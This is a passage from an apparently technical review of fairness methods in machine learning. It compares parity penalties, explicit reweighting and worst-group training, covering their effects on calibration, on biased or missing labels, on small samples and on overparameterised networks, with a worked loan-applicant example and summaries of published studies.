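The correction becomes less reliable when the model is restricted. The penalty shifts A's log-odds by 0.47 at a true probability of 0.1 and by 0.35 at 0.9. A logistic regression with one constant per group can't reproduce this varying shift exactly, so the penalty also changes the coefficients on income and payment history, and the formula recovers the true probabilities only approximately. Explicit weights shift the log-odds by a constant 0.69, which such a model can reproduce exactly if it is correctly specified.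 This advantage is real but narrow. If the true relationship is curved and the model fits a straight line, the weights also change the coefficients, because the best straight line depends on which people get the most weight.

The correction can fail when the model is group-blind. Suppose applicants with certain features repay 30% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. The model gives them all the same score, and no formula applied to that score alone can return 0.30 for those in A and 0.60 for those in B. The lender would also need each applicant's group, which it has chosen or been forced not to use.

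### Calibration after parity training

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured calibration before and after enforcing parity on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. They widened the differences in base rates by removing half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. They enforced parity by transforming the model's internal representations of people until their distributions were nearly the same in both groups, which makes the distributions of scores similar too. This differs from adding a parity penalty to the loss.

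The table compares the resulting calibration gap with the difference in base rates. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality, before and after.

| Task | Difference in base rates | Calibration gap, ordinary model | Calibration gap, parity | Ranking, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 25 points | 2 points | 23 points | 89%, 79% |
| Dutch occupations | 42 points | 22 points | 44 points | 90%, 71% |
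| Community crime | 54 points | 23 points | 55 points | 85%, 67% |
| Taiwan credit | 13 points | 8 points | 11 points | 75%, 68% |
| COMPAS | 30 points | 13 points | 24 points | 71%, 64% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 10 points | 1 point | 10 points | 84%, 83% |
| Enlarged heart | 8 points | 1 point | 7 points | 85%, 84% |

Under parity, the calibration gap was close to the difference in base rates on nearly every task, as the algebra predicts. On the Dutch data, women's scores averaged 22 points too high and men's 22 points too low.

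Four of the ordinary models were already poorly calibrated by group. None of the models received group membership as an input, so they could be calibrated within each group only if membership could be inferred from the other features. In the X-ray tasks, a separate classifier could identify sex almost perfectly from the model's internal representation, and the ordinary models' calibration gap was only 1 point. On the Dutch data, sex was harder to infer from the representation, and the gap was 22 points. Some of the miscalibration after parity training therefore comes from withholding group membership from the model, not from the parity requirement.

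On the Dutch data, ranking fell to 71% when Parikh and colleagues aligned the whole internal representation, but only to 81% when they aligned just the final scores. The calibration gap was 44 points with both methods.

On the task of detecting fluid in the lungs, strengthening the alignment reduced the gap in selection rates from 14.7 points to 7.0 and then 0.9, but increased the calibration gap from 1.3 points to 6.2 and then 10.1. The ranking measure fell only from 83.9% to 83.0%, so a hospital that checked only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the increase in the calibration gap.

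Parikh and colleagues also tested a squared penalty on differences in average scores among people with the same outcome, which targets equalized odds rather than parity. At a strength of 100 on the Dutch data, it increased the calibration gap from 22 to 41 points but reduced the gap in selection rates only from 30 to 27. The penalty probably pushed everyone's scores towards the same value, which makes the averages similar without changing who ranks above whom.

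Explicit weights can damage calibration too. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a language model to detect toxic comments, weighting each combination of mentioned identity and label in inverse proportion to its frequency, up to a limit of 50. The weights increased the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 1.3 to 4.2 points overall. This calibration error was already larger for comments that mentioned white or Black people than for comments that mentioned no group. The weights widened that gap from 7.7 to 23.2 points for comments that mentioned white people and from 8.5 to 23.0 points for comments that mentioned Black people.

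Another method, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss, made the error nearly equal across groups, but only by raising the overall error to 13.4 points. Surana then tried temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides everybody's log-odds by the same number. The best number was 1 for all three models, so the predictions didn't change. A single number can't correct errors that differ by group. Surana did not test a separate correction for each combination's known weight, which would be the natural repair.

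These weights did not target parity, and they were extreme compared with Kamiran and Calders's. The test set also had only 276 comments mentioning white people and 146 mentioning Black people, and this measure of calibration error tends to be too high in small samples. Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though, because Surana tested every model on the same comments. Among harmless comments that mentioned white people, the share with a toxicity score above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%.

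### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, connect accuracy, calibration and differences in error in one equation. They assume that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group. They then define two kinds of unfairness between A and B:

- Miscalibration, C, is how much more often members of B have the outcome than members of A with the same score.
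- Imbalance, I, is how much higher the scores of B's members are than those of A's members with the same outcome.

Both are weighted averages that count people most where the two groups overlap. For yes-or-no outcomes, the identity is

$$C + I \;=\; \text{MSE}\times\bigl[P(B\mid y=1)-P(B\mid y=0)\bigr]$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. The bracket is B's share of people with positive outcomes minus its share of people with negative outcomes. In the loan data, B makes up 87.0% of repayers and 74.1% of defaulters, so the bracket is 0.129. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget". Both kinds of unfairness can be zero only if predictions are perfect or base rates are equal.

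A step in their proof shows that the first term, miscalibration, equals the calibration gap multiplied by both groups' shares of the data. Under parity, average scores are equal, so the lender's C is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, regardless of how accurate the model is or what method produced it.

| Model for the loan applicants | MSE | Budget | Miscalibration | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
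| Each person gets their group's base rate | 0.242 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Everybody gets 0.46 | 0.248 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Perfect predictions, adjusted to parity | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.032 | −0.027 |

In the last row, the lender approves everyone who repaid and 40 defaulters in A. All 500 approved applicants get a score of 0.92, the share of them who repaid, and everybody else gets 0.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate model has a smaller budget. This conclusion needs care, since the budget in the last row is close to zero only because two much larger violations nearly cancel. Approved applicants in B repay far more often than those in A, and defaulters in A get loans that defaulters in B do not. Elzayn and Goldin themselves say that such offsets are a matter of arithmetic and not necessarily ethically acceptable.

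They tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German credit and bank marketing data, without giving the models group membership. They compared Kamiran and Calders's weights, Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient, several methods that adjust finished scores, and a logistic regression with a penalty on imbalance. Before measuring, they recalibrated every model with one correction for the whole population. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to lower accuracy, which enlarged the budget. As the penalty became stronger, imbalance fell, miscalibration grew and the total rose.

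These charted results can't show whether weights or penalties are more efficient at parity, because the methods did not all target the same criterion, and the penalty targeted imbalance instead of the parity gap. By the identity, if two globally calibrated models both have equal average scores across groups, they have the same net miscalibration, whether the designer used weights or a penalty. So explicit weights could be more efficient only by giving a lower squared error at the same gap, or by making the distortion easier to predict and reverse.

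## When the recorded base rates are wrong

The increase in errors from parity has so far been calculated as if the recorded outcomes were true. If group A's base rate is 30% only because its outcomes were badly recorded, some of the "errors" that parity adds are correct decisions. An efficient method then has to keep errors low against the true outcomes, which the training data do not contain.

In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues distinguish label bias, where the recorded outcomes are wrong, from selection bias, where the data do not represent the population. Their example of label bias is a US health algorithm that used cost of care to stand in for medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than others with the same risk score. Their example of possible selection bias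 is a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, whose training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same conduct, foreigners would be overrepresented among the recorded frauds.

Lower measured accuracy can be an improvement when past labels are discriminatory. Ionescu and colleagues note that predictions that depart from such labels can be desirable for that reason.

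### Repayers recorded as defaulters

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a simple model of this problem. In the model, the best possible classifier approves the same share of both groups and has the same error rate, e, in both, so the groups have equal true base rates. A biased process then relabels each positive in the disadvantaged group as negative with probability ν, regardless of the person's features.

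Suppose half of each group in the loan data is safe and half is risky. In both groups, safe applicants repay 80% of the time and risky ones 20%, so e is 20% and the true base rate is 50%. The lender's staff wrongly record 40% of A's repayers as defaulters, perhaps by treating late payments more harshly in A than in B.

| Applicants | Number | Truly repaid | Recorded as repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 100 | 80 | 48 |
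| A, risky | 100 | 20 | 12 |
| B, safe | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| B, risky | 400 | 80 | 80 |

The recorded base rates are again 30% and 50%. Only 48% of A's safe applicants are recorded as repaying, so ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects everybody in A. This classifier makes 220 errors on the recorded data, compared with 224 for the one that approves all the safe applicants. Measured against the true outcomes, the first makes 260 errors and the second makes 200.

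A demographic parity constraint corrects the mistake. Relabelling changes nobody's features, so the best classifier still selects half of each group. Among classifiers with equal selection rates, none has fewer recorded errors. A penalty on the gap in selection rates gives the same result for any μ between about 0.008 and 0.152. The model still rejects A's safe applicants if μ is below that range and approves A's risky ones if μ is above it.

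An equal-opportunity constraint, which requires equal true positive rates, also works. The best classifier approves 80% of the recorded repayers in both groups, because the relabelling affected safe and risky repayers alike. Equalized odds fails because it also requires equal false positive rates. Many of A's recorded defaulters actually repaid, so the best classifier appears to have a false positive rate of 37% in A and 20% in B.

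Blum and Stangl's explicit weight multiplies the loss on A's recorded positives by a factor Z, chosen to give A the same weighted base rate as B:

$$Z = \frac{1-\pi(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\pi)}$$

where π is the true base rate. Here Z is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The designer does not need to know ν, because dividing B's recorded odds of repayment by A's gives the same number. The 48 recorded repayers among A's safe applicants now count as 112, against 52 recorded defaulters, so the model approves this group. Among the risky applicants, 12 repayers count as 28 against 88 defaulters, so the model still rejects them.

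At μ = 0.08, the parity penalty's weights in A are 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same ratio, so the constraint and the explicit weight can correct A's labels in the same way. Kamiran and Calders's weights also give the right decisions here, because their cut-offs of 0.335 in A and 0.54 in B fall between the recorded repayment rates of risky and safe applicants.

### When the constraint needs a large majority

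Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for each constraint to recover the best classifier. If relabelling is the only bias, the conditions for demographic parity and equal opportunity reduce to the same inequality:

$$(1-e)(1-p_A\nu) > \tfrac12$$

The left side is the share of recorded positives among everyone the best classifier approves across both groups. For the loan applicants, it is 73.6%. A constraint ties A's decisions to B's, so B's correct labels can outweigh A's wrong ones if B is large enough.

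Suppose instead that the groups are equal in size, ν is still 40%, safe applicants truly repay 60% of the time, and risky applicants truly repay 40% of the time. The recorded repayment rate among safe applicants is 36% in A and 60% in B, or 48% overall. Under either constraint, the model with the fewest recorded errors now rejects everybody in both groups. The weight Z still recovers the best classifier. Blum and Stangl prove that it does so under relabelling alone, for any group sizes, any ν below 1 and any e below one half.

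These results correct Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity also fails under relabelling. Their worked counterexample involves missing records, which have a different effect from relabelling.

### When repayers are missing from the data

Suppose every record is correct, but A originally had 280 applicants, half of whom repaid, and the records of 80 repayers are missing. The remaining data again contain 60 repayers and 140 defaulters, but only 76 of these 200 people are safe applicants. Of those 76, 48 repaid, so ordinary training already approves safe applicants and makes the best possible decisions.

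A parity constraint now makes the model worse. The best classifier selects 38% of A's remaining applicants and 50% of B's. The model closes this gap with the fewest recorded errors by also approving 24 of A's risky applicants. The equal-opportunity constraint does not change the best classifier, because that classifier still approves 80% of the recorded repayers in each group.

Sharma and Deshpande's theorem for demographic parity also covers missing records, but its proof assumes that they leave the mix of features in each group unchanged. Its guarantee therefore does not hold when the designer measures the constraint on the incomplete data. A lender that had kept every application could measure selection rates on all of them, and the best classifier would then satisfy parity.

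The weight Z is again 2.33, and here it restores the true probabilities as well as the decisions. Favier and colleagues' theorems explain why. Missing records multiply a person's odds of a positive label by a constant for the group, the form of bias that Jiang and Nachum assume and correct with weights. Relabelling positives instead multiplies the probability by 1 − ν, so weighting gives A's safe applicants a score of 68% when their true probability is 80%. A lender that knew ν could recover the 80% by dividing the recorded 48% by 0.6.

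Weights can fail when both problems occur together. In a case adapted from Blum and Stangl, the disadvantaged group has 800 people, of whom 200 are true positives, and the features identify them perfectly. The data omit 400 of the 600 negatives, and then half of the positives are relabelled as negative. The recorded base rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%, which is also the true rate in the other group, so Z is 1 and changes nothing. Half of the true positives now have a negative label, and with slightly more relabelling the weighted model would reject them all.

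An equal-opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier in this case. In general it does so if and only if two conditions hold:

$$(1-p_A)(1-2e)+p_A\bigl[(1-e)\kappa_1(1-2\nu)-e\,\kappa_0\bigr]>0$$

$$(1-p_A)(1-2e)+p_A\bigl[(1-e)\kappa_0-e\,\kappa_1(1-2\nu)\bigr]>0$$

Here κ₁ and κ₀ are the shares of the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives that remain in the data, and p_A is the group's share before any records went missing. The constrained model rejects everybody if the first condition fails and approves everybody if the second fails. Both conditions hold for any amount of bias when the group is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third.

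| Problem in A's records | Parity constraint | Equal-opportunity constraint | Weight Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives relabelled | Recovers if B is large enough | Recovers under the same condition | Recovers |
| Positives missing | Fails | Recovers if B is large enough | Recovers |
| Relabelling and missing records | Generally fails | Recovers under the two conditions | Can fail |

Explicit weights have an advantage over a parity constraint when positive examples are missing from the data, and also under relabelling if the disadvantaged group is large or the outcome is hard to predict. But the right formula for the weights depends on how the bias arose, as Blum and Stangl point out. The equal-opportunity constraint works under more kinds of bias, and the designer doesn't have to estimate them.

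Sharma and Deshpande also relax the assumptions about the data, mainly for equal opportunity. The best classifier's error rate may vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is less than one half and the true base rates remain equal. For arbitrary data, they consider a classifier that can abstain on uncertain cases. If the best such classifier has equal true positive rates across groups on the cases it decides, a constrained model trained on the biased data agrees with it on those cases, under the same two conditions. For restricted types of model, the best model must also stay the best when the probabilities shift slightly. All the theorems assume unlimited data, but real samples from a small group may contain too few correct labels.

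### Shrunken outlines in image segmentation

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests a parity penalty on data whose correct labels are known. Its main experiment uses 30,000 face images, each with a mask that marks which pixels belong to the face. The researchers left the men's masks alone and shrank a chosen share of the women's masks at the edges. They trained neural networks on the altered masks and compared the predictions with the original masks.

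Their own correction gives the network each image's group label during training, so that it learns each group's outlining style. At prediction time, the network treats every image as if it belonged to the men's group. They also tried a form of explicit weighting, giving zero weight to pixels near the edges of the women's masks.

The table shows the results when half of the women's masks were shrunk. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the area that either covers.

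| Training method | Average overlap | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 5.5 points |
| Parity penalty | 93.0% | 5.6 points |
| Zero weight near women's edges | 91.5% | 7.9 points |
| Men's outlining style for everybody | 96.8% | 0.5 points |

Neither the penalty nor the zero weights helped. When all the women's masks were shrunk, the gap in Dice score, a similar measure, was 12.2 points with ordinary training, 12.1 with the penalty and 3.1 with the men's style. The penalty probably made little difference because it compares only the average predicted probability in each group, which doesn't show where the missing edges are. The study reports only one result for the penalty in each setting, so a different penalty strength might have done better.

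The penalty helped more on other images. For photographs of skin lesions, it reduced the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 to 13.6 points, but average overlap fell from 81.7% to 79.6%. The style correction reduced the gap to 6.7 points and raised overlap to 85.8%. These figures are less certain because the lesions have no single correct outline. On microscope images of cells, the penalty and the correction did about equally well, leaving gaps of 3.4 and 3.6 points, compared with 4.4 for ordinary training.

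A smaller experiment with 8,000 faces shows how much reliable labels help. Ordinary training left a gap of 10.7 points, and the style correction left 6.4. Training only on the men's images, which is equivalent to giving women a group weight of zero, reduced the gap to 1.3 points. Further training on 200 images with correct masks reduced it to 0.5. The researchers ran each method only once, but these differences are large.

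The biased masks also hid the improvement. In the main experiment, the style correction cut the true gap from 5.5 to 0.5 points, but the gap measured against the shrunken masks rose from 11.5 to 12.0. A designer without the original masks would have concluded that the correction had failed.

### Telling a true difference from a recorded one

In the loan records, A's safe applicants appear to repay 48% of the time and its risky ones 12%. Staff may have mislabelled 40% of A's repayers, or A's applicants may really repay at those rates, and the records fit both explanations equally well. The parity constraint adds 4 errors if the labels are correct and removes 60 if they are biased, but no algorithm can determine from these records which is true.

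If relabelled positives are the only problem, the recorded repayment rate for any type of applicant in A cannot exceed 1 − ν. A rate of 48% among safe applicants therefore rules out any ν above 52%, but it is equally consistent with no bias at all.

Comparing people with the same features can show whether a difference between groups comes from bias only if we assume that such people have the same chance of a positive outcome whatever their group. Favier and colleagues call this assumption "We're All Equal". Under it, the difference between 48% for A's safe applicants and 80% for B's must come from bias. But if A's applicants have less stable jobs and the data omit job stability, the difference could be real. The assumption still allows true base rates to differ when features differ between groups, whereas Blum and Stangl's results require true base rates to be equal.

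Automated audits have a similar limit. The segmentation study looks for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. Its estimated error rate for the face masks rose from 2.1% to 7.6% when the researchers shrank half of the women's masks, but only to 3.1% when they shrank all of them, because the model had learned to reproduce the errors. For the skin lesions, the audit flagged 27.2% of labels for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers changed anything. That difference could come from worse outlines or from images that are harder to segment.

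A practitioner therefore needs information from outside the training data. Rechecking a random sample of outcomes in both groups can reveal relabelling. If the lender reviewed the payment histories of 50 of A's 140 recorded defaulters, it would expect to find about 14 who had repaid. Rechecking cannot reveal missing people, because every remaining record may be correct. To find them, the lender needs the full list of applicants, including those it turned down, and it also needs some way to learn whether the missing ones would have repaid. Independent estimates of the true base rates also help. Blum and Stangl cite crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

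Without such evidence, choosing weights or a penalty to equalise the groups means assuming that their true base rates are equal. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can cause missed cases like those Ionescu and colleagues found in a minority group with a higher base rate.

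## Small samples and large neural networks

The weights and cut-offs calculated so far assume enough data to measure every rate accurately and a model that cannot memorise its training examples. Both assumptions may fail when a large neural network is trained on data from a few thousand people. Small samples make both penalties and explicit weights noisy, and fixed weights lose most of their effect in a network that memorises its data. Both problems reduce the designer's control, which is one of the two things "efficient" means here, along with accuracy for the minority.

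### A gap measured on six people

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, and a penalty uses the gap within each batch. If the minority is 5% of the data, a batch of 128 contains about six of its members. Suppose the model selects 30% of the minority overall. The selection rate among six people then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{6}} \approx 0.19$$

so a batch can easily show a rate of 17% or 50%. About one batch of 32 in five contains nobody from the minority, which leaves the penalty with nothing to compare. In the loan example, a batch of 128 contains about 26 members of group A, but the gap still has a standard error of 10 points, half its true size.

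Average scores are less noisy than yes-or-no decisions, but their noise doesn't simply cancel out over many batches. If the penalty squares the gap, its average value over batches is

$$(\bar s_A-\bar s_B)^2+\frac{v_A}{n_A}+\frac{v_B}{n_B}$$

where v is the variance of the scores within a group and n is the number of its members in the batch. Suppose the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. With six minority members in a batch, the minority's extra term is 0.04/6, or 0.0067, about the same as the penalty on a true gap of 8 points. The majority's term is only 0.0003. The model can shrink the minority's term by giving its members more similar scores, which makes it worse at telling repayers from defaulters in that group.

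A penalty on the absolute gap can instead make the true gap wider. If the true gap in average scores is 5 points, more than a quarter of these batches show a gap in the wrong direction, and the penalty then pushes at full strength towards a wider true gap.

Balanced batches with 64 people from each group reduce the standard error of the minority's selection rate to about 6 percentage points, although the same few minority members appear much more often. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm avoids batch noise by measuring violations on the whole training set. But if that set has only 50 minority members, their selection rate still has a standard error of 6.5 points. The groups' selection rates can therefore be equal in the training data but differ substantially among new applicants.

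### How weights shrink a data set

Weights that the designer sets in advance don't fluctuate from batch to batch, but they can make the result depend heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures this dependence:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

To find roughly how many equally weighted examples would give an average as precise as a weighted one, square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of their squares. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people belong to the minority, and the designer gives each of them a weight of 19 and everyone else a weight of 1, so that the two groups count equally. The weights add up to 1,900 and their squares to 19,000, so the weighted average of 1,000 examples is about as precise as an ordinary average of 190.

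Weights aimed at parity reduce the effective sample size much less than weights that equalize the groups. For the 1,000 loan applicants, group weights of 2.5 and 0.625 reduce it to 640, while Kamiran and Calders's weights leave 971 and the parity penalty's weights of 1.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 leave 960. The reduction is smaller because the parity weights mostly stay close to 1 and do not make a small group count as much as a large one.

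Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue that designers with limited data should weight a small group less than its size suggests. They work out the best weight for a linear regression in which two groups differ only by a constant. Let p be the minority's share of the total weight, p_tr its share of the training data, and p_te its share of the population on which the designer will judge the model. Setting p to p_te minimises bias, while setting it to p_tr minimises the noise in the estimates. For a large but finite sample, the best compromise is approximately

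$$p^*=\frac{p_{te}+\eta\,p_{tr}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\,p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})}$$

where n is the number of examples, d the number of features, σ² the variance of the noise, and a₁ − a₀ the difference between the groups. Take 1,000 examples, 18 features, a 5% minority, and a difference equal to one standard deviation of the noise. Then η is 0.4. A designer who cares equally about both groups should give the minority 37% of the total weight instead of 50%, so each member counts about 11 times as much as a majority member instead of 19. With 10,000 examples the best ratio rises to about 18.

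The opposite advice comes from Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*. They study last-layer retraining, in which the designer keeps most of a network fixed and retrains only its final layer. They weight by class, though their framework also covers groups. To give both classes the same error rate, the rarer class needs a relative weight of

$$\rho=\frac{1-c}{c}+\left(\frac{1-c}{c}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2c-\delta}$$

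where c is its share of the data and δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. With unlimited data δ is zero, and the formula gives the usual ratio of class sizes. For a class that makes up 20% of the data, with five examples per input, the weight is 7 instead of 4. With 2.5 examples per input or fewer, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

The two recommendations differ mainly because they serve different goals. Holstege and colleagues minimise average squared error, which a few heavily weighted examples can make unstable. Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error rate of the worse-off class and accept more error in the other class. Their formula assumes bell-shaped data and a squared loss, but in their tests on celebrity photographs the best weight also grew as the retraining data shrank. Under either goal, a designer with a small sample cannot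 work out the right weight from counts alone.

### When a network memorises its training data

A large network can often fit every training label, and fixed weights then have almost nothing left to multiply. If an example's loss is 0.0001, a weight of 19 raises it only to 0.0019. The log loss never reaches exactly zero, though, so training continues, and the reason the weights fade lies in what happens next. For a correctly classified example with log-odds m in favour of its label, the loss is approximately e^(−m) once m is large. Multiplying it by w gives

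$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as raising the required log-odds by 2.9. This increase is large when typical log-odds are 3 but trivial when they are 100. A network that separates the classes can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its log-odds, so the increase matters less and less as they grow. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of this diminishing effect.

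Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had found the effect experimentally. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels to make the true classes overlap did not change the result, because the networks memorised the wrong labels too.

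L2 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the network's parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, probably because it stops the log-odds from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the size of the parameters and did not help. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions, because it changes what the network can memorise. This is less attractive in last-layer retraining, where weights still work and discarding data increases the error. In one of Stromberg and colleagues' settings, where the smaller class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per input, their formulas give an error rate of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller.

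*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment on a smaller scale and mostly confirmed the finding. The effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data, and L2 regularisation again restored some of it when the classes were equal in size. When one class was much rarer, neither the weights nor the regularisation corrected the imbalance.

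Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights can still be useful. They trained a network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the common digits by step 40 but took 183 steps to distinguish the rare ones. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the final result is the same with or without weights, so the benefit depends on stopping training before it reaches that result.

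Many designers stop training early. Byrd and Lipton note that people usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, whereas the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. With early stopping the weights do work, but how well depends on the stopping point and the amount of regularisation. The designer can therefore no longer predict the shift in the scores from four counts alone, which is the main advantage of explicit weights in a logistic regression.

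### Penalties on error differences switch off

Some fairness penalties fail in the same situation. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that compares the scores of two groups among people with the same recorded outcome. The networks predicted whether a celebrity had blond hair, and the penalty was meant to make them miss the same share of blond men as of blond women.

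In a small network, the strongest penalty reduced the difference in missed cases from 49 to 37 points and raised the error rate from 4.7% to 5.5%. In the largest network, it reduced the difference only from 42.5 to 41.6 points. Large networks reached zero training loss after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps. By then they missed no cases in either group of the training data, so the penalty had no difference left to reduce, although a large difference remained on new photographs.

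Veldanda and colleagues restored the penalty's effect by preventing the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They used either early stopping or flooding, which reverses the direction of training whenever the ordinary loss falls below a chosen level. To compare methods, they set separate cut-offs for men and women that kept the difference in their rates of missed cases within 10 percentage points. The largest network then had an error rate of 5.8% without the penalty, 6.1% with the penalty alone, and 4.7% with the penalty and either early stopping or flooding.

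### Parity penalties stay on but may change no decisions

Veldanda and colleagues note that demographic parity is an exception, though they did not test it. A network that reproduces its training labels selects each group at its base rate, so the 20-point gap between the two groups of loan applicants remains and the penalty is still positive.

But a positive penalty does not always change the model. Suppose a network can give each of the 1,000 applicants any score, and the designer penalises the squared gap in average scores. With λ below 0.5, every effective weight stays positive, so the network still fits every label and the gap stays at 20 points. With λ at 1, the 140 defaulters in group A score 0.12 and the gap falls to 11 points. With an extremely large λ, they score about 0.29 and the gap closes. All 140 are still below the cut-off of 0.5, so the network approves the same people as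 before, 30% of group A and 50% of the other group.

Penalising a smoothed cut-off matches decisions better, but the penalty's gradient almost vanishes once the network has driven the defaulters' scores close to zero, so it has to act before the network memorises the labels. Even if the penalty closes the gap in the training data, it may do so by making the network memorise which defaulters to approve, which has no predictable effect on new applicants. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes this kind of overfitting in networks with fairness constraints and proposes fine-tuning only the last layer instead.

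### Direct tools for minority accuracy

Designers who want a model to work well for the minority have little reason to start with a parity penalty, because a model can select groups at equal rates and still be inaccurate. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested a parity-type penalty on a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. Women were 40% of the training data. With the penalty, the average area under the ROC curve for women across the five conditions fell from 75.3% to 73.1% on about 45,000 validation images. The average difference between the sexes grew slightly, from 0.7 to 1.1 points.

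On a separate test set labeled by radiologists, the difference grew from 4.7 to 7.6 points, but that set has only 234 images, so chance could explain much of the change. Another method in the same study always trained on whichever sex currently had the higher loss. It raised the figure for women to 76.2% on the validation images and from 78.1% to 84.0% on the test set.

Training for the worst-off group also limits accuracy differences. In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that if the lowest group accuracy is 90%, no two groups can differ by more than 10 points, because no accuracy exceeds 100%. They also adapt the approach to data without group labels, assuming only that every group makes up at least a known share of the data. If that share is 20%, the average of the 200 largest losses among the 1,000 loan applicants is at least as high as the average loss in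 any group. Reducing this average therefore lowers the upper limit on the worst group's loss. A parity penalty has no equivalent, because comparing groups' scores requires group labels.

Worst-group training also needs protection against memorising the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied it to three tasks, with groups defined by both the label and another attribute. In photographs of celebrities, the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Under standard settings, the networks fitted nearly all the training data, and worst-group accuracy on new celebrity photographs was 41.1% with either ordinary or worst-group training. Worst-group training also brought almost no gain on a language task, but it raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs from 60.0% to 76.9%. With early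 stopping, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 88.3% for worst-group training and 25.0% for ordinary training.

They then compared it with explicit weights, sampling every group equally often and tuning the regularisation and stopping point for each method. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, then average accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Explicit weights | Worst-group training |
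|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | 63.7%, 97.0% | 88.0%, 95.1% | 91.4%, 93.5% |
| Blond or dark hair | 47.8%, 94.9% | 83.3%, 92.9% | 88.9%, 92.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4%, 82.8% | 64.8%, 81.2% | 77.7%, 81.4% |

Weights achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks, but on the language task they did slightly worse than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that on the language task the weights overemphasised a rare group at the expense of others. Unlike fixed weights, worst-group training can reduce the emphasis on a group once its loss is low. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that for convex problems, such as logistic regression, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as worst-group training, but that for neural networks such weights may not exist. Idrissi and colleagues later found that simple balancing matched more complex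 methods, which suggests that the advantage of worst-group training is not general.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With strong L2 regularisation, accuracy on the bird task fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group, which had 56 training examples, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This made training focus more on small groups and raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

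Language models also need regularisation. *STaR-DRO* (2026) gives more weight to groups whose loss stays high, and tests the method on a version of Llama with about 3 billion parameters. Stronger L2 regularisation lowered held-out loss for every group, by 0.016 to 0.068.

### Turning a penalty into adaptive weights

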